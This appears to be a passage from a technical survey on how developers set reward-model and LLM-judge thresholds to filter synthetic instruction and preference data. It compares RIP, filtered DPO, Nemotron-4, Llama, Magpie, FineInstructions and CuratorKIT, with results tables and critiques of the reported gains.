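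Measuring a model's success over several attempts can show a loss that its average quality does not. In the WebSTAR results, raising the filter's cutoff from 4 to 8 increased success in one attempt from 40.2 to 42.5 percent but reduced success within four attempts from 64.9 to 62.7 percent. A filter that makes the model more reliable but less varied would produce this pattern, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

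ReST seems to have left enough variety in the model's outputs for best-of-N to work. Its best variant needed fewer than 10 samples to reach the reward that the starting model reached with 200, and its results kept improving with more samples. But Gulcehre and colleagues measured this with the same reward model that had filtered the data. A rising best score shows that the samples still differ in reward, but not how much they differ in wording, since two translations with the same score could be worded almost identically or quite differently.

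A filter can also remove difficult examples, which a scorer may mistake for bad ones. Lee and colleagues checked for this by measuring the complexity of FALCON's questions and queries before and after filtering, and found that it did not fall. Applying one threshold to all prompts can also change the mix of prompts, as *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) reported when filtering instructions by reward. Comparing topics before and after filtering would detect this change. Neither check requires training a model, so a developer can run both at every candidate threshold before choosing which thresholds to test in full.

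## Experiments on filtering prompts and preference pairs

Some training examples are bad because their prompts are bad. One prompt in *Instruction Quality Matters* is "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?", with no context to identify the needle or the monkey. A language model answered 2 centimetres on one attempt and 2.5 on another. Discarding the lower-scoring answer would not help, because the other is also a guess. A developer can instead use the scores of several responses to judge the prompt itself.

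This approach assumes that unclear prompts lead to worse responses, and also to more varied ones, because the model has to guess what the user wants. The researchers who reported the needle example tested both assumptions. They had a language model grade 1,500 prompts on seven criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and sorted the prompts into three groups by grade. They then sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Llama-3-8B and scored the responses with a reward model. In the highest-graded group, the best response to each prompt averaged 0.150 and the worst averaged 0.092. In the lowest-graded group, the averages were 0.128 and 0.063.

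Poor prompts therefore lowered both the best and the worst scores. The gap between them was about 0.06 in both groups, and only about 0.008 wider for the poor prompts. The test supports the first assumption well and the second only weakly.

### Rejecting Instruction Preferences

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, built a filter on these two assumptions, called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). It works in four steps:

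1. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the model that is about to be trained.
2. Score them with ArmoRM. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
3. Keep the prompt only if the rejected response scores high enough and is long enough, and if the gap between the two scores is small enough.
4. Train the model with DPO on the remaining pairs.

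Length is on the list because earlier studies had linked longer responses, including rejected ones, to better trained models.

The lowest of 64 scores is a sensitive test for occasional failures. If a share $p$ of the model's responses to a prompt are failures, the chance of at least one failure among the 64 is $1-(1-p)^{64}$. That is 47 percent when one response in 100 fails and 96 percent when one in 20 does. With only two samples and a failure rate of one in 20, the chance is about 10 percent.

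The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots that includes nonsense text and messages with no clear question. Yu and colleagues first tried cutoffs on one measure at a time, training a model with each cutoff and having ArmoRM score its answers to 470 validation prompts. They then combined all three measures, with cutoffs such as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The best combination set every cutoff at the median. The rejected response had to score at least 0.126 and be at least 1,878 long (probably in characters), and the score gap had to be below 0.042. Of 20,000 prompts, 4,538 passed. If the measures were independent, about 2,500 would have passed, so they partly overlap.

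The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The AlpacaEval2 figures are win rates corrected for length.

| Training data | Pairs | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| All prompts | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| All prompts, with a less extreme rejected response | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Prompts that a 405B LLM judge called useful | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
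| Filtered by rejected score and length | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Filtered by all three measures | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

Training on the filtered prompts scored 9.4 points higher on AlpacaEval2 than training on all the prompts. In their abstract, Yu and colleagues also report a gain of 8.7 percent on Arena-Hard, but their results show a rise from 37.9 to 43.1, which is 5.2 points or 14 percent. Their reported 9.9 percent gain on WildBench is relative and equals 4.1 points. The limit on the gap contributed little, since the other two measures had already raised the AlpacaEval2 score to 57.1.

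Yu and colleagues applied the filter to a larger pool until 20,000 pairs had passed. The model trained on these pairs scored 58.5 on AlpacaEval2, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on 20,000 unfiltered pairs. Training on more than four times as much filtered data raised the score by less than a point, so the choice of prompts mattered far more than their number.

They then used the same cutoffs for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and 44 percent of prompts passed, up from 23 percent. A stronger model's worst answers are better, and sampling only 32 responses per prompt makes the lowest score less extreme. A fixed cutoff on the lowest score therefore becomes more lenient as the model improves or the number of samples falls. Filtering still helped, raising the Arena-Hard score from 70.5 with all 40,000 prompts to 82.9 with the 17,725 that passed.

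RIP lowered performance in another setting. *Instruction Quality Matters* applied it to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained a version of Llama-3-8B that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 8.6 with RIP, 9.0 with a simpler reward filter and 11.9 with no filter. One possible reason is that the study sampled two responses per prompt, which makes the lowest score a poor guide to the prompt's quality. UltraFeedback also probably contains less nonsense than raw chat logs, so there is less to gain from discarding prompts.

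The same study proposes rewriting weak prompts instead. If the lower of two scores was below 0.13, GPT-4o graded the prompt, explained its faults and rewrote it, up to three times. Training on the result raised the score to 18.8. The researchers tried five thresholds, and DPO did best at about 0.13. They reported that about 30 percent of prompts fell below that threshold, but the lower score averaged 0.100 before rewriting, so more than half probably did.

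Three people reviewed each of 30 prompts along with its responses. For 23 of the prompts, the majority agreed with the reward model about whether the prompt needed rewriting. Rewriting can also change the task, and about 8 percent of rewritten prompts in a sample of 60 asked for something substantially different. When GPT-4o fills in missing details, it adds its own knowledge, which a filter cannot do.

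### What the prompt filter removes

Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the prompts, and it marked 31.6 percent of the original 20,000 as low in quality but none of those that survived filtering. When they filtered by the rejected score alone, 7.9 percent of the remaining prompts were low in quality, compared with 26.5 percent when they filtered by the gap alone, so the gap was a weak detector of bad prompts.

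The filter also removed every prompt that GPT-4 had declined to answer on safety grounds in at least one of three attempts. These prompts made up 12.3 percent of the original data. Refusals tend to be short and to score low, so a prompt that produces even one refusal is likely to be filtered out. Yu and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe prompts could make the trained model safer, and recommend safety tests as future work. Removing them could also make the model less safe, because the filtered data give it no practice at refusing.

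The filter also discards some clear prompts. If the length limit is in characters, the rejected response must have at least about 300 words to pass. The question about boiling an egg can be answered correctly in one sentence, so the filter would discard it unless even the worst response rambled. Programming and other technical prompts often have large gaps, and Yu and colleagues say these prompts are not necessarily bad. The filter can therefore shift the mix of prompts, as any single threshold for all prompts can. The reward model's prompt-dependent constant affects one of the two score measures, but not the gap.

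### Whether the judges share the reward model's biases

The experiments used ArmoRM to choose the pairs, to filter the prompts and to score the models in the search for cutoffs. The final benchmarks use other scorers, but all three are LLM judges, which may give high scores to the same traits as ArmoRM.

Longer answers don't explain the WildChat results. On AlpacaEval2, the model trained on filtered prompts wrote slightly shorter answers than the one trained on all prompts (an average of 2,048 characters against 2,134), and the win rate already corrects for length. Other features of style could still matter. The trained 8B model scores 57.8 on AlpacaEval2, just above GPT-4o's 57.5, but GPT-4o leads by 74.9 to 43.1 on Arena-Hard and by 59.3 to 45.6 on WildBench. The 8B model has therefore probably learned something that AlpacaEval2's judge scores especially highly.

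*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on WildChat prompts, using different scorers to decide which of two responses was better. In the paper's own method, a language model writes a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each prompt. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then grades each response on every item, with help from short programs for items that code can check exactly. The table compares length-corrected AlpacaEval scores, which come from an LLM judge, with scores on two benchmarks that test specific constraints. IFEval uses programs to check constraints such as a required word count, and FollowBench measures how often a response meets all the constraints in a prompt.

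| Scorer used for DPO | AlpacaEval | IFEval (strict) | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.2 | 72.5 | 71.4 |
| ArmoRM | 38.1 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 41.5 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| Checklists | 37.1 | 72.6 | 75.3 |

Training on either reward model's choices raised the AlpacaEval score, but the trained models became slightly worse at following exact instructions. Some of these drops are small, and with Skywork the score rose by 0.8 on a looser version of IFEval that allows minor formatting differences. Still, a higher AlpacaEval score after such training does not guarantee better instruction following. Yu and colleagues' benchmarks included no program-checked test like IFEval, so it is unclear how much of the 9.4 points reflects better answers.

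They also tried two other sources of scores. When Llama 3.1 405B replaced ArmoRM as the scorer, filtering still helped but much less, raising AlpacaEval2 by 4.2 points and Arena-Hard by 1.4. On HelpSteer2, where people had rated the responses, filtering raised AlpacaEval2 from 25.2 to 34.6 and Arena-Hard from 26.8 to 35.0. But the best filter there ignored the ratings and only required the rejected response to have a length of at least 1,303, so this result supports filtering by length and provides no evidence for filtering by score. The trained model's answers on AlpacaEval2 also grew from 1,733 to 1,941 characters, so longer answers may explain part of the gain from HelpSteer2, at least on Arena-Hard.

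### Filtering prompts that a model has written

Developers can also apply these filters to generated prompts. Yu and colleagues had a model write 20,000 new prompts, each time showing it eight WildChat prompts that had passed the filters as examples. Of the new prompts, 18,812 met the cutoffs for score and length, compared with 16,261 when the examples came from unfiltered WildChat.

Removing the 6 percent that failed raised the AlpacaEval2 score from 53.6 to 60.2. It also lowered Arena-Hard from 43.7 to 42.1, which is within the margin of error, and WildBench from 44.8 to 42.5. The 6.6-point gain on AlpacaEval2 seems large for such a small change in the data, so some of it may be variation between training runs.

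*CoT-Self-Instruct*, a later study by several of the same researchers, simplifies the filter for generated prompts. A model analyses two example prompts from the same category, such as business or programming, then plans and writes a new one. The researchers sample several responses to the new prompt, score them with a reward model and use the lowest score for the prompt.

A single score cutoff had shifted the mix of topics, so they generated 32 prompts from each pair of examples and kept the highest-scoring one, which is best-of-32 applied to prompts. With 5,000 pairs, this kept 5,000 of 160,000 prompts. Every pair contributes exactly one prompt, so no topic can disappear.

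The 32 candidates are still different prompts, so the reward model's constants do not cancel. Candidates written from the same two examples probably have similar constants, which should limit the error. The rule may also favour easy prompts, since a prompt the model never fails will have a higher minimum score than an equally clear but harder one.

The researchers report that filtering improved results further. On AlpacaEval2 and Arena-Hard, models trained on the final data beat those trained on WildChat prompts or on prompts generated without the planning step. The same reward model, Athene-RM-8B, filtered the prompts and chose the preference pairs. To stop answers from growing longer during training, the researchers adjusted its scores for length, so that the shorter of two similarly rated responses ranked higher. Their main filter for maths problems used no reward model. It discarded a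 problem if the answer generated alongside it differed from the model's most common answer over repeated attempts.

### A threshold that moves with the policy

In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier method that compares each preference pair with what the policy can already do. They were concerned with chosen responses that are better than the rejected ones but still poor. DPO makes a chosen response more likely whatever its quality, which takes probability from other responses, including better ones. They argue that good responses among the rejected ones matter less, because a model that avoids one good answer can still write many others.

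In filtered DPO, the policy writes one new response to every prompt before each pass through the data. A reward model scores the new response and the chosen one. If the new response scores higher, the method drops the pair for the rest of training. More pairs are dropped as the policy's responses improve, so the developer never has to set a threshold. Both responses answer the same prompt, so any constant the reward model adds to every score for that prompt cancels in the comparison. The reward model learns from the same preference pairs as the policy, so the method needs no additional labels.

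Using a single sample makes the rule noisy, and the chance of discarding a good pair grows with repeated passes. Suppose a chosen response is better than 90 percent of the policy's responses. Even if the policy never improved, the chance of discarding that pair within ten passes would be $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent. Morimura and colleagues tried requiring the new response to win by a margin, which should protect such pairs, but larger margins generally made the results worse. Making the policy's samples less random did not help either.

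They tested the method on data of mixed quality. In half of the pairs, the chosen response was the better of two samples, and in the other half it was the best of 16. A large "gold" reward model selected these responses and later scored the trained policies. Ordinary DPO did worse on the mixed data than on pairs whose chosen responses were all the best of 16. With filtering, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy trained on the mixed data did about as well as one trained with ordinary DPO on only the better pairs. In a smaller test, the mixture hardly affected PPO with a reward model, though PPO's overall results were no better than DPO's.

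A second experiment used dialogues from Anthropic. A quarter of the responses came from the original dataset, and the policy's starting model generated the rest. GPT-4o compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. Filtering raised the win rate from 54.3 to 62.8 percent on questions about helpfulness and from 89.1 to 94.4 percent on questions about harmlessness. The GPT-4o comparison is a useful separate check because the gold model had also labelled the generated training pairs.

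Filtering helped less when quality was uniform, improving the result by 4.1 percent (standard error 1.9) on data made up only of the better of two samples. All the policies had at most 2.8 billion parameters. The method also ignores the quality of the rejected response, which is central to RIP, a later method.

### Large gaps or small gaps

RIP discards pairs whose scores are far apart. The checklist study instead keeps only the 40 percent of pairs that differ most on at least one requirement, on the grounds that similar responses offer little to learn from.

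The researchers compared two ways of ranking the pairs, by the gap in overall checklist score and by the largest gap on a single requirement, and dropped the pairs with the smallest gaps. When they dropped 20 or 40 percent, the two rankings gave nearly the same results. When they dropped 90 percent, performance fell sharply on both benchmarks with either ranking. They concluded that training benefits from some of the harder pairs.

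The fall may also be due to the smaller amount of data, since the study reports no run with a random sample of the same size to rule this out. The full dataset had about 130,000 prompts, and the main experiments used two passes with 1,024 pairs per update. With the same settings, the last 10 percent of the data would provide only about 25 updates, compared with about 200 after dropping 20 percent.

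*Instruction Quality Matters* gives a theoretical reason for preferring smaller gaps. DPO weights each pair's effect on the policy in proportion to $\sigma(-u)$, where $u$, the quantity inside the $\sigma$ of the DPO loss, measures how far the policy has learned to separate the two responses. If the rejected response is nonsense, the policy separates them quickly. A pair with $u=3$ has a weight of 0.05, while a pair with $u=0.5$ has a weight of 0.38, about eight times as much.

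However, $u$ is zero for every pair when training starts, so all pairs have a weight of 0.5 at that point, whatever their gap in reward score. The argument holds only if pairs with large reward gaps become easy for the policy during training, which the researchers state as an assumption.

The argument for using pairs with larger gaps is that their labels are more reliable, as Peng and colleagues showed in calibration tests. Training on a close pair therefore pushes the policy in the wrong direction more often, and the pair's higher weight amplifies the error.

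The two studies also measure the gap differently. RIP compares the best and worst of 64 responses, while the checklist study compares two random ones. If scores for a prompt are normally distributed, the average gap is 4.7 standard deviations in RIP and 1.1 in the checklist study, so a gap that RIP counts as small would be exceptionally large in the checklist data. The gap between the best and worst of 64 varies by chance by only about 14 percent of its average, so it mostly measures how varied the responses to that prompt are. The gap between two random responses varies by 76 percent of its average, so a small gap often means only that the two happened to get similar scores.

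The number of responses can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues found a slight advantage for small gaps even on HelpSteer2, which has two responses per prompt. Models trained on the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps scored 0.148 on ArmoRM's validation measure, compared with 0.146 for all pairs and 0.144 for the quarter with the largest gaps. On WildChat, the half with smaller gaps scored 0.185 and the half with larger gaps 0.180. Unlike the checklist experiment, these comparisons between small and large gaps use equal amounts of data, but ArmoRM is the only judge.

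The two studies' results differ less than their filters do. Both found that training only on the pairs with the largest gaps gave worse models, and the checklist experiment does not show that dropping close pairs improved anything. The remaining argument for dropping close pairs is that their labels are unreliable, which applies mainly to the very closest ones. A developer could set both a lower and an upper limit on the gap, but neither study tested using both.

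## What developers disclose about their filters

A technical report on a finished model describes how the developer produced the training data. It seldom shows a particular filter's effect, because that would require training a second model without the filter. Such reports are therefore good evidence of what developers commonly do, but only weakly support the claim that it works.

### Nemotron-4 340B

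The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) is one of the fullest early accounts. In it, NVIDIA describes a family of language models and the reward model it used in training them. Language models generated over 98 percent of the data for supervised and preference fine-tuning. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for HelpSteer2, the dataset NVIDIA used to train the reward model.

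HelpSteer2 contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. NVIDIA explains in a developer post that people graded each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity (the depth of expertise needed to write it) and verbosity (the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for). The reward model predicts all five grades. NVIDIA chose this design over training on pairs because it found that separate grades work better for distinguishing helpful answers from merely long ones.

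A filter needs a single number, however. On the reward model's information page, NVIDIA recommends this weighted sum:

$$0.30\,\text{helpfulness}+0.74\,\text{correctness}+0.46\,\text{coherence}+0.47\,\text{complexity}-0.33\,\text{verbosity}.$$

Complexity counts for more than helpfulness. If two answers differ only in their complexity grades, the one graded 2 scores 0.94 higher than the one graded 0. A filter that uses this sum would put a correct answer about boiling an egg at a disadvantage, because writing it takes no expertise.

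The effect of a threshold also depends on which score the filter uses. NVIDIA's *Reward Models*, a page of software documentation, shows the grades for an answer about what to see in Paris: 1.62 for helpfulness, 1.65 for correctness, 3.31 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and 0.52 for verbosity. The weighted sum is 3.32, and nearly half of it comes from coherence. A filter with a threshold of 3 would keep this answer if it used the sum and discard it if it used helpfulness. The technical report mentions a weighted sum but does not give the weights NVIDIA used to filter its own data.

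For supervised fine-tuning, a model wrote three-turn conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. NVIDIA scored each conversation with the reward model and dropped those below a "predetermined threshold", whose value it does not give. The model generated the conversations greedily, always taking the most likely next token. This gives the same text every time, so NVIDIA had no alternative responses to choose between, and a threshold was the obvious way to filter.

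The reward model scores every assistant turn, but NVIDIA does not explain how it combined the scores for three turns into one. If it averaged them, two good turns could offset a bad one and the conversation could still pass the threshold, which could not happen if it used the lowest score.

This filter covered a minority of the supervised data. About 800,000 examples were for coding, and an LLM assessed whether their instructions and solutions were correct and of good quality. The general stage, which included the filtered conversations, used 200,000 examples.

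NVIDIA also found that the scores depended on where the prompts came from. It had Mixtral, another company's model, answer both generated prompts and real ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On average, the reward model gave higher helpfulness scores to the answers to generated prompts. NVIDIA inferred that the real prompts were harder, since simple prompts are easier to answer helpfully.

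If that is right, a single threshold discards more of the answers to real users' questions. NVIDIA balanced its sources of prompts before filtering, but it does not report the mix afterward. Some of the difference may come from the reward model's prompt-dependent constant rather than from difficulty.

NVIDIA also changed the generator over time. It started with Mixtral, trained an early Nemotron model on the resulting data, and then used that model to generate the next round. The new generator was stronger, but it came from the same family as the reward model. Since reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own family, a rise in the share of conversations passing a fixed threshold would overstate the improvement. NVIDIA publishes no pass rates for either round.

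### NVIDIA's preference pairs

To decide which response in a preference pair was better, NVIDIA used a reference answer or a checking program wherever one was available, for example in mathematics. Most prompts had neither. For these, an LLM judge at first compared the responses, and NVIDIA kept a pair only if the judge gave the same verdict when the order of the responses was swapped. In later rounds, the reward model scored each response, and NVIDIA marked the higher-scoring one as preferred.

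NVIDIA made this change because of results on Chat-Hard, the part of the original RewardBench in which the two responses are hard to tell apart. The reward model picked the better response 87 percent of the time, while the LLM judge did so 54 percent of the time, barely above guessing. But in NVIDIA's own comparison, two GPT-4 models scored 74 and 75 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81 percent, so the 54 percent reflects a weak judge. The test also compares two responses to the same prompt, so it supports using the reward model to rank pairs but provides little evidence about using it with a threshold. Even for pairs, high RewardBench accuracy did not guarantee good training results. The chatbot that Frick and colleagues trained with this reward model came last in their human vote.

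The preference training had two stages with different filters. In the first, NVIDIA trained on 160,000 pairs with DPO. It noticed that DPO made both responses less likely, even when the chosen one was good, so it added a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response. Imitating poor responses would harm the model, so where no reference answer was available, NVIDIA used the reward model to select pairs with high-quality chosen responses. This is one of the few filters in the report for which NVIDIA gives a specific reason, though the reason justifies only having a threshold, not any particular value.

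In the second stage, NVIDIA used 300,000 pairs and filtered the chosen responses with what it calls a "less harsh" filter. It also gave the imitation term a small weight, at the bottom of the range it tried in the first stage. A looser filter makes sense if the model imitates the chosen responses less, but NVIDIA doesn't give this as its reason.

This stage replaced DPO with a method called reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which uses the size of the gap between the two scores. Let $\Delta r$ be that gap and let $u$ again be the quantity inside the $\sigma$ of the DPO loss. With $p=\sigma(\eta\,\Delta r)$ and $q=\sigma(u)$, the loss is

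$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The loss is zero when $u=\eta\,\Delta r$, and NVIDIA set $\eta$ to 1. For the two egg answers, whose reward gap is 1.5, DPO would keep pushing $u$ upwards, while RPO stops when $u$ reaches 1.5. NVIDIA wanted to keep the model from unlearning rejected responses that are only slightly worse than the chosen ones. RPO is thus an alternative to discarding pairs whose gaps are too large or too small. The prompt-dependent constant cancels in $\Delta r$, but it still affects the filter on the chosen response.

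The benchmark results can't show which filter was better, because NVIDIA changed more than the strictness of the filter between the two stages. It also changed the loss, the number of pairs and the weight on imitation, and it ran the new stage three times. From the end of the first stage to the end of the second, the score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench rose from 7.90 to 8.22, and the share of IFEval prompts with every constraint met rose from 61.7 to 79.9 percent. NVIDIA had built some of its training prompts from IFEval's templates for checkable instructions, which probably accounts for part of the IFEval gain.

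NVIDIA's post for developers describes a simpler method: generate responses, rank them by whichever attribute matters most, and keep the best. As evidence, it cites a version of Llama 3 70B that NVIDIA trained on 100,000 rows of generated conversations. This model matched or exceeded Meta's instruction-tuned version on several benchmarks. The post gives no result for unfiltered conversations, so the success may be due to the generator rather than the filtering.

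### Rules that avoid a fixed score

Meta's reports on its Llama models describe rules that select responses by rank. For Llama 2, Meta sampled several responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward score (Touvron et al., 2023). Meta justified this by pointing to the gap between the highest and median rewards, which grows with the number of samples. Meta used the same reward model to select responses and measure the gap, so the gap is not independent evidence of quality.

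Meta repeated the process over several versions. When it trained one version only on samples from the version before it, the model became worse at writing rhymes, so Meta included the best samples from all earlier versions. Keeping the top response to every prompt can't remove a topic from the data, but the model can still lose a skill that is missing from the latest samples.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the next generation, describes an additional step. Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt and kept the best. It then rated an example high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama 3 model gave it the highest grade. For general English text, the model used a three-point scale covering accuracy, instruction following and presentation. The two scores often disagreed, and Meta accepted an example if either score met its threshold,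 because this combination had the best recall on an internal test set.

A rule that passes an example when either scorer approves it should have high recall. If each scorer independently approved a quarter of the examples, 44 percent would pass, compared with 6 percent if both had to approve. But a bad example also passes if just one scorer wrongly approves it, and recall doesn't measure such errors. The test therefore supports combining the scorers more strongly than it supports setting the cutoff at a quarter.

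*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compares each response with a baseline. The researchers gave Llama 3 only the opening marker of a user's message, had it write the rest of the message, and then had it answer the resulting prompt. One of their quality measures is the reward score of that answer minus the score of a base model's answer to the same prompt. A base model has had no instruction tuning, so a positive difference suggests that the example could teach the base model something.

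Zero is a natural threshold for this measure, because above it the reward model scores the new answer higher than the baseline. None of NVIDIA's filters has a cutoff with such a clear meaning. Comparing against a baseline cancels the prompt-dependent constant in the reward, but mediocre responses can pass if the baseline is weak.

### Judges, rubrics and rules in 2026

Several accounts from 2026 describe filters without a preference reward model. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses an LLM judge small enough to run on a vast amount of text. The researchers turned web documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers, so that a model could learn from question answering from the start instead of from raw text. They drew about 18 million templates from real users' queries, matched them to documents and filled them in. The answers are mostly direct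 excerpts from the documents.

Flow Judge, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, then graded each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 4. A 1 means the answer is irrelevant, and a 5 means it addresses the query without vague or repetitive content. In practice, the judge also caught badly filled templates and answers that the document didn't support.

Patel and colleagues trained models with and without the filter, which most developers don't do. All the models had 1.8 billion parameters, and those in each comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so the filter's effect is separate from the effect of having less data. They ran the comparison on two collections of web text, with about 23 billion and about 300 billion tokens. MixEval measures accuracy against reference answers, and MT-Bench-101 uses an LLM judge's grades out of 10.

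| Benchmark | 23 billion tokens, unfiltered | 23 billion tokens, filtered | 300 billion tokens, unfiltered | 300 billion tokens, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval (%) | 30.1 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| MixEval-Hard (%) | 20.2 | 19.2 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| MT-Bench-101 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The filter made little difference to accuracy and slightly raised the judge's grades in both cases. On AlpacaEval, the filtered model beat the unfiltered one 61.4 percent of the time with the larger collection, but only 46.5 percent of the time with the smaller one. The results for the larger collection support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that filtering improves performance overall, especially on AlpacaEval, but those for the smaller one are mixed. The clearest gains are in LLM judges' assessments, so the filter may have improved the style of the answers more than their content.

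The experiment compares a cutoff of 4 with no cutoff, so it doesn't show whether 3 or 5 would have been better. Patel and colleagues set another threshold by hand, the minimum similarity of 0.865 between a template and a document. They say that this and several other choices reflect a limited computing budget rather than systematic tuning.

*RubricHub* (2026) scores responses using a rubric for each prompt. An LLM grades the criteria that require judgement, and programs check the others. Each response's score is its total divided by the rubric's maximum, so it falls between 0 and 1. The researchers discard responses that score below a threshold $\tau$ and keep the highest-scoring one that remains. Unlike best-of-N, this rule can reject every response to a prompt.

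Dividing by the maximum does not make scores comparable across prompts. A response that meets six of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.6 whether the criteria are demanding or trivial, so the threshold is stricter for prompts with harder rubrics. The researchers also use rubric scores as the reward in later reinforcement learning, so an error in a rubric can affect both stages.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes filters with narrower aims. Rules remove endless repetition, harmful content and personal information. Specialised models find text that mixes languages unnaturally, and a final check removes examples that overlap with benchmarks. The process left 871,000 examples, totalling 7.23 billion tokens. The report mentions no general quality score in describing these filters, although it says the whole pipeline emphasises verifiable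 answers.

Those examples average about 8,300 tokens. Nemotron's reward model accepts only 4,096, so it could not have scored many of them whole, and it was trained on chat responses. Length may be one reason developers of reasoning models and agents use other checks. In another example from the same year, the programs for graphics processors in *MusaCoder* had to compile and give the right results. These few accounts are not a survey, and a developer who doesn't mention a preference reward model in one stage may still use one in another.

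### Software that leaves the threshold to the user

Many developers filter data with ready-made tools, whose examples can become defaults. NVIDIA's tool, NeMo Curator, includes the methods used for Nemotron-4 340B. *Synthetic Data Generation*, NVIDIA's guide to these methods, explains how to obtain the five grades for a conversation and says they can be used to filter a dataset, but doesn't recommend a cutoff. Another NVIDIA guide, *Quality Assessment & Filtering*, gives thresholds only for simpler measures, such as a minimum of 80 words.

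NeMo Curator can store scores in one step and filter by them in another, so a developer can score the data once, then look at the distribution of scores, read examples near a possible cutoff, and try several cutoffs. This saves a lot of computation when the reward model has 340 billion parameters.

CuratorKIT, an open-source library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), includes a filter called RewardGate, which is an LLM judge despite its name. The judge grades a response on dimensions such as helpfulness, honesty and depth, and the average has to reach a threshold that the user sets. The examples in the documentation use 0.7 in some places and 0.6 in another, with no reason given for either.

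CuratorKIT keeps a preference pair only if the chosen response reaches the threshold and the rejected one falls below it. Its developers argue that two good responses provide too little contrast to learn from. RIP, the prompt filter by Yu and colleagues, does nearly the opposite and keeps pairs only if the rejected response scores well. CuratorKIT's rule also measures contrast poorly. With a threshold of 0.7, it keeps a pair with scores of 0.71 and 0.69 but drops one with scores of 0.95 and 0.75, although the second gap is ten times as wide.

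CuratorKIT tries to repair many of the examples it rejects. When an answer fails a check on whether its source text supports it, the library can generate up to five new versions and accept the first that passes. When an answer fails RewardGate, a model rewrites it to improve the weakest dimension, and the same judge grades it again. Repairs can produce better answers, but they also create more chances for a bad answer to pass. If the original and five new versions were all bad, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 47 percent. A threshold of 0.7 with repairs is therefore more lenient than the same threshold without them.

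CuratorKIT, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, records each run's settings, the number of examples that passed each stage, and the reason for each rejection, including the score. If developers published these records, readers could calculate the retention rates that most technical reports omit. ReST, the translation study with rising thresholds, at least published its full list of cutoffs, and *Bagpiper* gave both its cutoff and the share of examples that passed.

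The table sets out the rules, with "undisclosed" where a developer reports filtering but leaves out the figure or the reason.

| System | Scorer | Threshold rule | Retention rate | Stated justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Preference reward model | Highest-scoring of several responses | One response per prompt | The best sample has a higher reward than the median one |
| Llama 3 | Preference reward model and LLM judge | Top quarter by reward score, or top grade from the judge | At least 25%; total undisclosed | Best recall on an internal test set |
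| Nemotron-4 340B, conversations | Reward model trained on ratings | Minimum score; value undisclosed | Undisclosed | Keeps only high-quality data |
| Nemotron-4 340B, DPO pairs | Same reward model where no reference answer exists | High score for the chosen response; value undisclosed | Undisclosed; 160,000 pairs kept | Avoids imitating poor chosen responses |
| Nemotron-4 340B, RPO pairs | Same | Looser than for DPO; value undisclosed | Undisclosed; 300,000 pairs kept | Undisclosed |
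| Magpie | Preference reward model | Score minus that of a base model's answer | Depends on several filters together | The answer improves on the base model's |
| FineInstructions | LLM judge | At least 4 out of 5 | Undisclosed | Higher quality, with mixed results in a direct test |
| Bagpiper | LLM judge | Average above 3 on five criteria | 75% | Removes the lowest quarter and spares the middle of the distribution |
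| RubricHub | Rubric graded by an LLM and programs | At least τ, then the highest score | At most one response per prompt | High-quality examples before reinforcement learning |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Rules and specialised models | Removes specific faults | 871,000 examples kept | Data integrity and consistent language |
| NeMo Curator | Chosen by the user | Set by the user | Varies | Left to the user |
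| CuratorKIT | LLM judge | Set by the user; 0.6 or 0.7 in examples | Recorded for every run | None for the example values |
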